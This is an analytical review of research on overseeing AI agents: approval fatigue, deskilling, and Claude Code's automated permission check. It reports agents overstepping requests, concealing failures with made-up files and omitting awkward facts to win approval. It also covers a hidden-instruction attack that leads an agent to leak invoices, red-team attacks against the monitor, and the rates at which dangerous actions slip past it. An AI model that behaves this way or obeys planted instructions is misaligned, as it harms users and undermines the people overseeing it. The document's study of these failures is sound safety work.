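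Even a single property can be hard to rate. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. Of these, 62.1% only read information, while 21.5% belonged in the least reversible class. Sufi then reviewed a sample, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had suggested. Only 75 of the 148 new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more cautious. The sample included every tool from two of the middle classes, which probably lowered the agreement. Waghmare and Sufi do not treat either set of ratings as correct. Some of the differences arose because it isn't possible to tell from a tool's name who could repair the damage or whether outsiders would see it first.

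### Tasks that turn dangerous midway

A good rating can also go out of date during the task, so the framework calls for continuous monitoring. If a reversible part of the task fails, the system can give it to another agent automatically. If the part is critical and irreversible, the system must stop or call a person. It should also withdraw an agent's access when it detects suspicious behaviour.

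Setting autonomy task by task requires something to notice the danger, and agents often fail to act on what they find. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in which the agent should go ahead with one version and hold back from the other. The best model got both versions right in 59.5% of the pairs. In 74% of the cases where the warning sign appeared only during the task and the agent failed to hold back, the agent had already received the warning. Several agents cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The models were no more likely to hold back when a task involved changing something than when it only involved finding information. The study includes GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 but not the newest models, which may do better.

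In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether agents adjust to risk. They took records of agents at work, changed one feature of the situation, and asked 20 models for the next action. When they removed a review that would have preceded the action, 52.3% of the cases that had been safe became unsafe. The models often carried on as if someone would still catch their mistakes. The leading models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when there was a safe way to do what the user asked, but in 27–40% when there was none.

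Sometimes no single step looks dangerous. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a supplier's note, copies the raw invoices into a file, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted. In an experiment with 80 people, those who saw a conventional request approved 55% of the forbidden actions, while those who saw what the steps added up to approved 24.2%. With a complete log of the steps, the figure was 32.5%, and the difference between that and 24.2% could be due to chance.

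Contract-first decomposition splits a task into small parts that are easy to check, but this can hide what the parts do together. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that harmful intent may become visible only when someone combines the results.

A fixed rule can help by taking the agent's earlier steps into account. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once the agent has read data, treats any tool that can send data out as irreversible unless the user has approved the recipient. They applied it to recordings of past runs, including 29 in which they could identify the action an attacker wanted. The rule would have required approval for all 29 actions, while a simpler rule of asking before every change would have covered 18. All of the improvement came from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. On 1,209 harmless runs, the rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests and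 the simpler rule 1,895. It improved security in this test but did not save people's attention, and saving attention is much of the appeal of treating tasks differently.

### Commercial pressure

The organisation that rates a task usually also pays for the checks. A shop could save wages by deciding that refunds are not critical, and a company selling agents could leave out checks so that its agents are faster and cheaper than a rival's. Tomašev and colleagues expect this pressure to cut checks and worry that safety will become a luxury that poorer users can't afford.

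Their answer is to guarantee every user a minimum level of reliability and to impose "safety floors", checks that nobody may skip for certain kinds of task, such as financial transactions or handling health data. A floor is cruder than a rating because, unless it includes a threshold, it treats a $5 refund and a $5,000 one alike. But a company can't lower it by rating its own tasks generously. The paper leaves open who would set and enforce the floors. An independent body that issues autonomy certificates could enforce some limits, although Feng and colleagues allow that body to be a for-profit company. If developers paid it and could choose among several such bodies, it would have a reason to be lenient.

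### Trials of task-based delegation

Tomašev and colleagues do not report testing their framework, and they present their suggested technical additions as illustrations. *AESP* (2026), a proposal for agents that make payments, calls the framework conceptual and matches its own components to the framework's requirements. Others have tested only parts of the idea.

Gu (2026), in *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents*, proposes sorting requests by type, sending each to the model that does best on that type, and adding a second model as a check on types where people often struggle to pick the better answer. Gu tested the sorting on past comparisons of chatbot answers, without live users. Knowing the request type raised the accuracy of predicting which answer people preferred from 54.1% to 54.8%, a very small gain on which to base delegation decisions.

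*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test with people. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. Another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

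The rules gave weaker protection than judging every action. On average, 4.2 of the seven unrequested actions went through in the group with rules, compared with 2.8 in the other group. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When the agent did ask, they approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions, while the other group approved 40.3%. The rules reduced the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

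Only ten of the 35 people who set rules chose "never" for private data. It would have been the best rule, because the day's tasks did not require any private data, but people could not have known that in advance, and in real use the same rule might have blocked something they needed. They also had only four broad categories to set rules for. A shop applying the full framework could write narrower rules, such as letting the agent pay claims below $50 if the courier has confirmed the damage, and people might be more willing to set those in advance.

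## The view that human oversight must be redesigned around the overseer

Setting autonomy task by task leaves the hardest decisions to a person and assumes that person will be ready to make them. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes people less ready. She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, but researchers now apply her argument to AI agents.

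### The irony of automation

Designers who consider operators unreliable automate everything they can. The operators keep the tasks the designers could not automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

Taking over control requires practice. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while inexperienced ones overshoot and have to correct themselves. Operators who have only watched for a long time may perform like beginners, and they usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the job is harder than usual. They also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but an operator responding to an alarm has no time for that.

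Experiments had also shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even an attentive operator faces what Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" when a company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person, then asks the operator to check those decisions.

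The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so they brought skills to the job that later operators would never acquire. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

### How overseeing an agent could wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the same thing is happening to people who supervise AI agents. In their words, "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh also worked on the paper against fully autonomous agents, but this one is about agents that people already use, including those that ask permission for each action.

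The problem starts with the user being both the agent's customer and its supervisor. An employee who gives the shop's agent a complaint to handle wants the complaint settled quickly, but must also judge whether each of the agent's actions is accurate, safe and appropriate. Every careful check delays the settlement.

The record of the agent's work is also too long, and grows too quickly, for a person to follow. It can include the agent's written reasoning, its plans, the tools it chose, the inputs it gave them, and its messages to other agents. Even a simple question, such as why the agent changed its plan, may be impossible to answer in practice. The written reasoning may not help, since it doesn't always reflect what led to an action.

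Most requests are fine, so approving them becomes a habit. As people approve many requests in a row, they pay less attention, which is called approval fatigue. Two biases make it worse. Automation bias makes people more likely to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and anchoring makes them more likely to agree with a suggestion they saw before forming their own view. For example, an employee who reads "full refund recommended" before reading the complaint is more likely to think a full refund is right.

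As the employee moves from doing the work to watching the agent do it, they become less aware of the situation. By the fortieth request, they may not remember which similar claims the agent has refused. Over time, they may also lose the skill of settling complaints, and a new employee who has always had the agent may never learn it.

These changes happen at different speeds. Someone can start approving carelessly within an afternoon, while losing a professional skill probably takes months. Evidence that people stop reading an agent's output therefore doesn't show that they have become worse at their jobs, and the paper's argument depends on both changes.

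### Developers who supervise coding agents

The most detailed evidence on attention comes from Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. They interviewed 17 software developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. Most had at least seven years of programming experience, and 12 used agents every day. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

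The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They wrote standing instructions, blocked certain actions, drafted plans with the agent and split work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Afterwards they reviewed the result, often using one of four shortcuts:

- They assumed that the agent had followed its plan, so they checked the plan.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
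- They skimmed the agent's output and explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they did not know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had reviewed every line, and it all "looked legit". Another spent a surprisingly long time on a change as small as a font size, because they had not written the code and did not understand it well.

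One developer still read and approved every line, because colleagues would expect them to know exactly how the code worked. Others let agents "run wild" on prototypes but closely checked additions to existing systems, which roughly matches the advice to set autonomy task by task. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the shortcuts necessary adaptations rather than laziness. The study did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through or whether anyone's programming had got worse. The developers also gave their agents fairly small tasks, so the study provides little evidence about supervising an agent that runs for days.

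In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched engineers at work instead of asking them about it, but the sample was only four people, all from one large software company in the Philippines. The engineers used a coding agent to write a script that copied data between Excel files. They paid close attention while planning. When the agent began to produce a lot of text, two looked away from the screen, and another made the remark that gave the paper its title. In a survey straight afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

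However, the script had produced the right file, and an engineer can judge that without knowing the number of functions. The study also had no comparison group of engineers checking a colleague's script. It shows how attention can fade during a single task, which fits the early part of the argument, but it can't show a loss of skill.

### How strong is the evidence of skill loss?

The evidence is stronger for people who are still learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, randomly assigned 52 developers to complete two short programming tasks with or without an AI assistant. The tasks used a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. All the developers then took a quiz on the library without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored 17% lower and, on average, had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

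How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the users into six patterns. Average scores ranged from 65% to 86% in the three patterns where people kept thinking about the code, for example by asking for explanations, and from 24% to 39% in the other three. But people chose their own way of working, so the more capable or interested developers may have asked more questions. The assistant was a chatbot that answered when asked, and an agent that does the whole job may leave people even less to learn from.

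*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who had asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, though those who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that people in controlled experiments repeatedly get better results with AI help, but their ability without it afterwards is unchanged or lower. It does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

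Evidence that experts lose skills they already have is more limited. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 highly experienced doctors in Poland who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Zhou (2025) reviews the study's design in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four clinics introduced software that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

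The fall is large, but the software may not have caused it. The patients examined before and after differed in some ways, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in this study and calls it an early signal.

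A later trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period when they used similar software, and measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
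|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse at the end than at the start. Six doctors' rates fell, five rose and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

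The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people work unaided again. That would be better news for doctors than for overseers of agents, who have to catch mistakes while they are relying on the software.

AI help can reduce what people learn from a task, at least in the short term, but the evidence that it erodes experts' skills is weak and conflicting. The paper's central claim is about people who supervise agents for months, and none of these studies followed such people.

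### The feedback loop

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest that careless approval could change the agents themselves. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of the models' output, and often evaluate agents partly by how frequently users reject their work. If a developer counts every approval as a success, training could reward work that is easy to approve.

Suppose the shop's agent can write that the courier damaged the coffee machine parcel and recommend a $180 refund, or it can add that the claim is four days late and that the policy leaves such cases to the staff. A tired employee approves the first request and puts off the second. An agent trained on these responses could learn not to mention that a claim is late. Its requests would then be even easier to approve, and the employee would have less reason to read them.

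This could happen without anyone intending it. In a hypothetical example, an alert employee approves 90% of sound requests and 30% of unsound ones, so an agent gains 60 percentage points of approval by being right. A tired employee approves 90% and 85%, which reduces the gain to 5 points. If leaving out awkward details adds 8 points, the tired employee approves an unsound request that omits them 93% of the time and a sound request that includes them 90% of the time. Training on approval alone would then favour the unsound one.

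The paper calls this loop "potential" and doesn't report any agent that has gone through it. Mitchell and colleagues do cite evidence for some parts of it, such as that users prefer and trust chatbots that flatter them, and that agents sometimes make up a file to conceal a failure. But nobody has shown that overseers' fatigue changes approvals enough to affect training. Developers could also break the loop by rewarding results they have checked in some other way. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. They see this as a reason to doubt that human feedback will keep correcting the models, but it also means that tired users would have less influence on the models.

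### Six remedies

Most of the paper's remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and a few are its own proposals. Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these remedies on agents, and they call for others to do so. They expect combining several to work better than using any one alone.

Deliberate friction makes people think before they can agree. For example, the shop could have an employee record "pay" or "refuse" for a late claim before seeing the agent's recommendation. This should prevent anchoring, and it leaves a record of how often the employee and the agent disagree. It also uses up much of the time the agent saved, so it suits only a few important decisions.

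Fewer, larger decisions save attention for the cases that need it. The agent could prepare forty changes of address and show the old and new versions together, so that the employee makes one decision instead of forty. Seeing related actions together can also reveal their combined effect. But asking less often can let more unrequested actions through, as it did in Yan's experiment. The experiment's day of 18 actions was probably too short to cause serious fatigue, however.

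Planted errors test whether employees are still paying attention. The shop could add a refund request for an order that nobody placed and block the payment if an employee approves it. An employee who misses several of these could take a break, change tasks or get more training. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on airport baggage screening, where staff see artificial images of threats. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. Telling employees straight away which errors were planted might avoid this. But the test is also workplace surveillance, and a manager could use the results to judge people's performance.

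Tomašev and colleagues also suggest practice without AI, which keeps up the skills needed to judge the agent's work. An employee might settle every tenth complaint without the agent. Bainbridge similarly proposed that plant operators control the process by hand for a short part of each shift. The Norwegian trial suggests that such practice may restore skills, though it did not test how much practice is enough.

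Rotation limits how long anyone spends approving requests. One employee could supervise the agent in the morning, then answer the telephone in the afternoon while a colleague takes over. But the colleague arrives without knowing what the agent has been doing. The operators Bainbridge described needed up to half an hour to learn what a plant had been doing, so frequent rotation could reduce fatigue but leave the agent with an uninformed overseer.

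The last remedy is to give oversight to someone who does not gain from approval. If an employee's bonus depends on closing complaints quickly, someone else should review the refusals. This addresses the conflict between being the agent's customer and being its supervisor. Like rotation, however, it works only in organisations, because a person who uses an agent at home to book a holiday has no colleague to act as supervisor.

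Users may dislike these measures. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely too heavily on AI to systems that reduce such reliance. A company that adds friction could therefore lose customers to one that doesn't. However, people do not always prefer the easier job. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual control. Watching a machine is boring and carries a lot of responsibility, and some overseers might welcome doing the work themselves.

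### Will people adapt?

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the effects on thinking are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks a person to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That difference is real, and people seem unlikely to outgrow the limits on attention that Bainbridge described.

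Their other replies are weaker. They cite people's own reports of losing focus and a study that found less connectivity in the brains of people writing essays with a language model. But people would naturally think less about an essay while software writes it for them, and this need not mean they have lost any ability. Another of their replies is that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt in time. This may be true, but the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed had already adapted by planning more and assigning smaller tasks. It isn't yet known whether these habits catch enough errors or will last when agents take on longer jobs.

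### Will better tools be enough?

Another objection is that overseers mainly need clearer explanations and better records. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they reply that explanations can be wrong, can anchor the overseer's judgment, and require careful reading that tired people no longer do. Better screen design also cannot give an employee a break or remove a bonus for fast approvals.

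This reply is convincing but incomplete. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, even people who saw the combined effect of the agent's steps approved nearly a quarter of the forbidden actions. The experiment did not test whether breaks or rotation would help people catch those actions, and the case for the organisational measures would be much stronger if someone had.

### Will alignment make oversight unnecessary?

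The most far-reaching objection is that human oversight will become obsolete as developers get better at alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such systems, and that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. The second point doesn't show that oversight will remain necessary, because rules can change. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) offers a more practical reason for keeping people involved. It cites several earlier systems that performed better with a person taking part than alone, although this advantage may shrink as agents improve.

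A better reply is that people want different things from the same agent. The customer with the cracked tank wants an exception to the refund policy, while the shop may want to discourage late claims. However well the agent follows intentions, someone has to decide whose intentions count. But this supports human control over policy, and the shop could set its policy on late claims once without approving each refund.

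Mitchell and colleagues also argue that training on human preferences can't solve the problem, because worn-out users would reward the wrong behaviour. This argument depends partly on the feedback loop, which is still a hypothesis. It also doesn't answer a more modest form of the objection, that an agent need not be perfect if it makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it. Breaks and practice can keep overseers alert but can't make them better judges than a very capable agent, so Bainbridge's impossible task would remain.

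Bainbridge thought that people overseeing a computer could judge only whether its decisions were broadly acceptable. She also thought they could not stay attentive enough to catch rare faults, so an automatic alarm had to do it, and someone would then have to notice if the alarm stopped working.

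## The view that automated checks should replace routine human approval

If people can't stay attentive enough to catch rare faults, software could check for those faults instead. Anthropic has taken this approach with Claude Code. Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users before taking most actions that edited files, ran commands or used the network. Since August 14, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans have started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions and blocks the risky ones. A later release extended this default to every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Users can still choose to approve actions themselves.

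Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change on the grounds that people rarely examine individual requests closely, that an automated check catches more dangerous actions than people do, and that agents can work longer when they don't have to wait for a person. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to a business's live systems.

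### How people treat permission requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of the individual requests they see. A few months earlier, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. Most requests are probably for harmless actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If 97% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them.

But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may reject a harmless plan simply because they want something different. Still, the contrast suggests that people think harder about a task's direction than about each command.

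Many people had already stopped approving every action. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users who ran Claude Code in a terminal had written rules that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests switched off. An automated check would add protection to these sessions, but people who had chosen their own setting keep it unless they agree to switch. The new default mostly affects people who had kept the old one, and they lose a human check.

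Reading everything an agent does is becoming impractical. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read all their agents' output. Few companies use agents this heavily, but any company that did would have to choose what its staff read.

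### A test with 1,053 people

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command could not run, even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated check.

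The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while the check blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can work out the full comparison.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked the command | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed the command | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Of the 116 commands that got past the check, the testers caught six, so using both would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

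Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. Anthropic does not report how it decided when the dangerous command would appear. If it appeared late mostly for testers who clicked through requests quickly, some of the fall may be due to differences between testers rather than the number of requests they had seen.

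Approval fatigue can't explain the whole result, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh. Some may not have understood the commands, and others may not have cared about files that weren't theirs. A developer protecting months of work would probably refuse more often. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual.

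A reviewer must also approve harmless commands, since one who refused everything would catch every dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in this study. In its earlier evaluation, which used 10,000 actions from its own employees' sessions, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that allow it to use their data. An AI model graded each session for harm, which it counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

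These percentages could mislead because they describe only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 1,000 sessions, and five in each involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 80 manual sessions and 200 automated ones, including all ten harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.5%, although both modes were equally safe. Nothing in Anthropic's account shows that this happened, and flagging could also make automated mode look less safe than it is. But we can't tell which mode is safer without knowing how many sessions each mode had and how the systems chose which to flag.

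The users also differed, because at the time people had to turn auto mode on themselves. Those who did may have been more skilled or given their agents safer work. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that users of auto mode at companies that adopted it complete about 25% more code changes.

Single incidents show more clearly what the check can do. In one of Anthropic's own sessions, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The check blocked the action and left the user to decide what to do next. An employee asked to approve the action would have refused too, but only if they were paying attention.

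### Outside tests and critics

Anthropic studied its own product and earns more if people use agents for longer tasks. No independent group seems to have repeated the tester study. The closest outside work, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested the automated check but did not compare it with people. It used 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left unclear how far the agent could go.

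The check missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, compared with 17% of 52 real overstepping actions in Anthropic's own evaluation in March. *Measuring the Permission Gate* attributes the gap to the different kind of work and does not treat it as a contradiction. Ji and colleagues also tested the check months before it became the default, and Anthropic has strengthened it since. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that 89% holds for everyday work, because people often give vague instructions.

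Anthropic hired two outside organisations to attack the system. Apollo Research, an AI safety testing company, supplied artificial attacks. Anthropic used some of them to improve the check, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without the check was only 0.09%, which would amount to less than one success in 720 attempts, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of what the check adds.

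In a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But Willison points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions. Willison would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That would limit the damage even when both the person and the check miss something, but it would also limit the work an agent can do.

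### The risk over fifty steps

A reviewer who catches some of an agent's errors lowers the chance that one gets through. For the earlier example of 50 independent steps, each with a 1% chance of error:

chance of an uncaught error = 1 − (1 − 0.01 × share of errors missed)^50

The detection rates above give very different answers.

| Reviewer | Share of errors missed | Chance of an uncaught error in 50 steps |
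|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100% | 39% |
| Testers in Anthropic's study | 86.4% | 35% |
| Automated check, same study | 11% | 5% |
| Automated check, real overstepping actions | 17% | 8% |
| Automated check, deliberately unclear requests | 81% | 33% |

Human approval at the testers' rate is hardly better than no approval. The automated check does much better than the testers on clearly dangerous commands, but on unclear requests it does little better than the testers did on clear ones.

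These figures are only illustrations, because the studies measured how often reviewers stopped actions that were dangerous or went too far, and most errors are neither. If the shop's agent misreads a delivery date and pays a $180 refund the customer isn't owed, the payment looks like any other. The check is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, so it might catch almost none of these mistakes. An employee who knows the refund policy might catch a larger share of them than the testers did of the dangerous commands.

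Agents' errors also tend to cluster, and a reviewer's may too. If the check misses one misread date, it will probably miss the next, so the 5% figure could be wrong even if the check catches 89% of errors on average.

Fewer uncaught errors per task may also not mean fewer in total. At these rates, a company that switched from the testers' level of approval to the automated check would have as many tasks with uncaught errors as before if it ran between six and seven times as many tasks. Since auto mode is meant to let agents do more work, the extra tasks will probably offset some of the gain in safety.

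### From approving to interrupting

People who stop approving each action may still supervise the agent in other ways. In its February 2026 study of how people use agents, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of them, while people who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of its turns (the work it does between a human input and its next stop), compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions.

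Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee their agents. New users who approve every action can object before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs correcting.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted, and the data can't show whether they were watching during those turns. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had already received enough help.

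Anthropic offers other explanations for the rise. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default at the time pushed new users towards approving each action. Users who reach 750 sessions also liked the product enough to continue, and they may have supervised it differently from the start.

Among Anthropic's business customers, 87% of tool calls on very simple tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes might be hardest to spot. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often on harder tasks, and on those tasks it stopped more often than people interrupted it, though it may not have stopped at the right moments.

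The study recommends that regulators not yet require a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It recommends that they instead ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene. This approach suits programming, where people can test code and usually undo a change. Intervening is less useful once a customer has read a mistaken email from the agent.

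The study also gives only limited support for an automated default, because the experienced users had chosen automatic approval themselves and had learned over hundreds of sessions when to interrupt. New users now get automatic approval by default, before they have that experience.

### Better forms of human review

Anthropic compared its check with people who approved commands one at a time, which is one of the worst ways to use human attention. In Yan's experiment, people who judged every action refused about 60% of those that went beyond the instructions. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the combined effect of an agent's steps refused about 76% of the forbidden actions. With a 76% refusal rate, the chance of an uncaught error over 50 steps would be about 11%.

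These results aren't comparable with the testers' 13.6%, because the tasks were different and much shorter. But they show that how much people catch depends heavily on what they see and how often they are asked for approval. A person could review one plan and two or three serious actions, and the automated check could handle the rest.

Some companies already divide the work roughly this way. Anthropic describes a team at Adobe whose agents build and check web pages in auto mode, then hand the finished changes to engineers for review. The engineers still need to find any errors, and a review at the end can't reverse an action an agent has already taken outside the company.

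To test whether replacing routine approval with an automated check is safer, researchers could randomly assign developers working on their own projects to approve every command, to rely on the check, or to use the check while also reviewing plans and grouped actions themselves. Anthropic has compared only the first two, on a project that nobody owned. Its results are good evidence against relying on constant approval, but not evidence that automated checks are better than well-designed human review or a combination of the two.

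### Consent

An agent that requests permission is also asking the user to agree to an action, which is a separate question from whether the action is dangerous. The shop's owner may be entitled to delete five years of customer records, and doing so may be a sensible way to save money, but the agent still needs to know that the owner wants them deleted.

An automated check has to infer what the user has agreed to from what they said earlier. If the user says "tidy up the old records", this could mean archiving them, deleting duplicates or deleting everything. Anthropic examined the overstepping actions that the check let through in its March evaluation and found that, in most cases, the check had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had already agreed. Anthropic wrote at the time that switching to the check was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully approve every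 action.

Someone who approves a request without reading it hasn't given much consent either, but they could have refused, and they know they were asked. In *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, Vonk (2026) describes turning the mode on in June as a choice whose consequences Vonk accepted. A default also applies to people who never thought about it. Anthropic notifies users of the change, so they can object, but accepting a setting once is much less specific than agreeing to delete a particular file.

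Whether an employee or an automated check approves the agent's action, the approval is on the shop's behalf, and the customer with the cracked tank hasn't consented to it. Neither arrangement requires anyone to ask what the customer would accept.

### Understanding and judgement

People may lose little control over what an agent is trying to do if they stop approving each of its actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, using a model to identify each session's main decisions and who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when the work was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as which files to change.

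This division works only if people's decisions about the plan are their own. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts studied data and recommended whether to continue a policy. They worked with Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026). For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two reasonable options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts did not know about the coin flip.

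The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When later asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. The coin flip for the recommendation itself had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance.

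Both options were reasonable, so the analysts made no clear mistake by agreeing, and some may have found the arguments convincing. But a different coin flip would have led most of them to a different analysis. An automated check would have had nothing to block, because the agent did nothing dangerous and stayed within its instructions. Approving each command would not have helped either, because the agent influenced the analysts through its advice. If the analysts had written down their own choice before reading the agent's case, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest for other decisions, they would at least have known when it had changed their minds.

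## Does delegating to a machine make people behave less honestly?

An agent's advice can change what people decide, and delegating work to an agent might also change what they are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 experiments in four main studies to test whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether the machine complies with requests to cheat.

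### The die-roll task

The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns that many US cents, so someone who rolls a 1 can earn five cents more by reporting a 6. Cheating in this task predicts fare-dodging on public transport, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

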